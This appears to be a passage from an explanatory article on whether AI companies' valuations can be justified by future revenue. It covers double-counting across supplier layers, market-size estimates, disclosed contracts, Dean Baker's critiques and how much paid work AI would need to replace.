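The required growth depends heavily on what counts as AI spending. Peterson cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI software and services will bring in $1.04 trillion in 2026. From that base, spending would have to grow by only 17 percent a year to reach $5 trillion. Gartner's categories are different, though, and may count payments between businesses more than once.

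Businesses worldwide spend well over $1 trillion a year on software. Shifting existing software budgets to AI would probably not be enough to create a $2 trillion pool, and it certainly would not be enough for a $5 trillion one.

AI revenue has recently grown much faster than 35 percent a year. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about ninefold in ten months. But Anthropic can grow by taking customers from OpenAI, which doesn't increase total AI revenue. Growth of 35 percent a year is also much harder to sustain for ten years than for one.

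### One customer's $100 in four sets of accounts

An investor who adds up AI companies' revenue will overestimate how much end customers spend on AI, because the same money passes through several layers of suppliers. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI application, and each company in the chain pays the next. For simplicity, the cost of the cloud company's chips is spread over the time it uses them.

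| | Revenue | Paid to the next supplier | Staff and other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $40 | $45 | $15 |
| Model provider | $40 | $22 | $12 | $6 |
| Cloud company | $22 | $12 | $6 | $4 |
| Chip maker | $12 | – | $4 | $8 |
| Total | $174 | $74 | $67 | $33 |

The four companies report $174 of revenue from a customer who spent $100. Only their combined profit of $33 can support the value of their shares, and each company's shareholders have a claim only on that company's part of it. If investors paid ten times revenue for every company, they would pay $1,740 in total, or almost 53 times the combined profit.

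In this example, model providers receive 40 percent of customers' spending, so *c* is 0.4. If OpenAI and Anthropic took 80 percent of the model providers' share, customers would have to spend $8.7 trillion a year to support Peterson's stricter case and $2.3 trillion to support the easier one. The real value of *c* should be higher because many customers, such as ChatGPT subscribers, buy directly from model providers.

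Investors in different layers can also make conflicting assumptions. A model provider's shareholders may expect its profit to rise from $6 to $16 because computing will become cheaper, while the cloud company's shareholders expect it to keep collecting $22. Both groups can be right only if the provider cuts other costs or the customer pays more, directly or through the application company.

Cloud companies already need a lot of revenue to justify what they have spent. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several estimates, which closely agree that companies will need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030, five to six times what they earn now. Adding this to the $2.79 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic need in the stricter case would also count some revenue twice, because the two companies pay much of their revenue to cloud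 companies.

If all of the extra revenue were rent, though, and $22 of every $100 customers spent went to rent, as in the example, customers would have to spend at least $11 trillion more a year by 2030. The actual figure is lower because the hyperscalers also sell their own AI products and use AI to improve their advertising. Cummings expects AI to produce trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but not soon enough to justify the investment.

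Valuing several layers as one business avoids counting payments between them. The Chinese analysis *从故事到估值* (坦途宏观, 2026) does this for the AI operations of hyperscalers and model providers, which it estimates investors value at $5.5 trillion. If AI revenue reached about 3 percent of world output, as electricity's has, the combined business could be worth twice that with profits as high as in software, or nothing with profits closer to a utility's. Each year of delay before demand took off would reduce its value by $0.3 trillion to $0.8 trillion.

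Total profits across the economy set another limit. Baker calculates that if Nvidia's investors expect to earn 15 or 20 percent a year, Nvidia would have to make 25 or 30 percent of all corporate earnings in 2036. This result depends heavily on the assumed return, because investors who would accept 10 percent need much less profit.

### Charging for whole jobs

Optimists expect AI companies to compete for the money businesses spend on wages, which is much more than they spend on software. Suppose a business spends $600,000 a year on ten customer-service workers and $30 a month per worker on their software, or $3,600 a year. If AI does half their work and the AI company charges a quarter of the wages saved, it earns $75,000 a year, about 21 times the software budget.

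This reasoning leads to very large market estimates. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer, was more than $30 trillion. SpaceX put its own market at $28.5 trillion. For comparison, the entire output of the United States is about $32.5 trillion a year. Investors can't add the two companies' estimates together because both hope to sell AI to many of the same customers.

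Anthropic would need 5 percent of $30 trillion to reach the $1.47 trillion of revenue in Peterson's stricter case. But the $30 trillion reportedly measures the value of the work, and customers may pay far less than that for AI to do it. In the law-firm example, competition let firms buy a $10 tool that saved $100 of staff time. At that ratio, $30 trillion of work would bring in $3 trillion for all AI companies, and Anthropic would need about half of that revenue.

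Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist interviewed by Nolan, thinks it makes sense to measure the market by the work AI can do. But Brunicki warns that specialised products built on cheaper open models could reduce Anthropic's market share. Brunicki also expects professional investors to rely on their own cash forecasts.

Doing whole jobs could also lower margins, because someone has to adapt the AI to each customer and fix its mistakes. Peterson compares ServiceNow, whose cash flow was 34.5 percent of revenue in its 2025 financial year, with the consulting company Accenture, where it was 15.6 percent. If OpenAI and Anthropic took more of customers' spending but had cash margins of 15 percent instead of 25 percent, they would need 96.9 percent of a $5 trillion pool instead of 55.8 percent.

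### What the contracts disclose so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have announced several ways to earn money beyond selling access to their models. Peterson searched 61 public documents for details and found that most omit how much the companies will receive.

| Activity | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | OpenAI's trial passed $100 million a year in under six weeks | How much profit it makes |
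| Accounting and IT services | OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings | The size of its stake |
| Installing AI for businesses | OpenAI controls a deployment company; Anthropic reportedly has a minority stake in a similar one and committed about $300 million | What either will earn after other investors' claims |
| Laboratory products | Ginkgo sells a product developed with help from OpenAI's GPT-5 | Whether OpenAI gets a royalty |
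| Drug research | Anthropic reportedly bought Coefficient Bio | Whether it has a drug candidate |

Advertising is the most developed of these, and it lies outside the spending pool because advertisers pay instead of users. For advertising to supply a tenth of the $2.79 trillion in the stricter case, OpenAI and Anthropic would need $279 billion a year from it, slightly more than Google earned from advertising in 2024. Taking that money from Google and Meta would support OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations but weaken the case for Google's and Meta's. *The Big Problem With AI* (Baker, 2026) raises a similar doubt about Meta's free Muse app, whose advertisements may partly replace those on Facebook and Instagram.

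Royalties and fees for results are still mostly proposals. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief suggested both licensing and payment by outcome for scientific work. Royalties could be very profitable, because the drug company would pay for manufacturing and sales. But in the stricter case, the two model providers need almost $700 billion of cash a year. A 5 percent royalty on $700 billion of annual drug sales would bring in $35 billion, about a twentieth of that.

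A stake in another company is worth much less than you would expect from the company's revenue. If a services company has sales of $10 billion and a 10 percent profit margin, a 20 percent stake entitles the owner to $200 million of profit. The terms of the investment can reduce that amount further. Peterson cites a report that outside investors in OpenAI's deployment company get a minimum return of 17.5 percent, though their profits are capped.

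Customers may also decide to develop the technology themselves. The robotics company Figure stopped working with OpenAI because it wanted models designed for its own robots. Ginkgo could use OpenAI's GPT-5 more easily because Ginkgo's laboratory had a clearly defined way to test the experiments the model proposed.

### Baker's case that cheap AI is enough

In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) writes that he thinks most people will never need the expensive models that could produce trillions of dollars of revenue. He says frontier models cost as much as $40 per million tokens written, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheap models cost 50 cents. The cheap models can compete with Chinese ones, but Baker doubts that anyone could sell enough tokens at that price.

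In *The Big Problem With AI*, Baker describes a lawyer who finds Anthropic's product very useful and pays $20 a month for it. If a million American lawyers did the same, Anthropic would earn $240 million a year.

But that figure probably understates what law firms would pay for agents. Uber caps its engineers' AI spending at $1,500 a month per tool. If a million lawyers each spent that much, AI companies would earn $18 billion a year, 75 times Baker's figure. Even then, Anthropic would need about 80 professions of that size, each spending that much, to reach $1.47 trillion.

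In *The AI Economics Don't Add Up*, Baker (2026) says he thinks the AI giants need $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. At 50 cents per million tokens, that could buy enough tokens for 1.6 million 20-page papers a year for every American household. But agents use most of their tokens to read and write files that no person will ever see, so the volume is less absurd than the comparison makes it sound.

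Current usage is a better comparison. If all of Anthropic's customers paid the 90 cents per million tokens that Ramp's customers paid in September, its $80 billion run rate would equal about 89 quadrillion tokens a year. Baker says earning $500 billion would take a quintillion tokens, which is only about 11 times as many. That makes the volume plausible, although Baker's price is for tokens a model writes, while Ramp's average also includes the tokens it reads.

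Businesses also still spend most of their AI money on the best models, contrary to Baker's claim that almost nobody has a use for them. Baker also suspects that most heavy users are other AI companies that depend on venture capital, which may be a more serious problem for the spending pool. If a startup collects $100 from customers and pays a model provider $150, only the $100 is spending by final customers. Investors supply the other $50, as in Slok's argument. If Baker is right, today's pool is smaller than the providers' sales, but nobody has published figures that show by how much.

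### How much work AI would have to replace

Damodaran argues that the largest estimates of the AI market depend on AI replacing workers instead of just helping them. How much work AI would have to replace depends on how much cheaper it is than people. Employees receive about half of the world's output in pay and benefits, or roughly $60 trillion a year. If AI companies charged half as much as the workers they replaced, then to earn $5 trillion they would have to replace workers who receive $10 trillion, about a sixth of the world's pay.

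If competition pushed the price of AI work down to a tenth of workers' pay, AI companies would have to do work that would cost $50 trillion in wages to earn the same amount. To do that much work without replacing most of the world's workers, they would have to find work that businesses do not pay people to do today. Much of that work goes undone because customers value it at less than the cost of hiring someone, which also limits what AI companies can charge for it.
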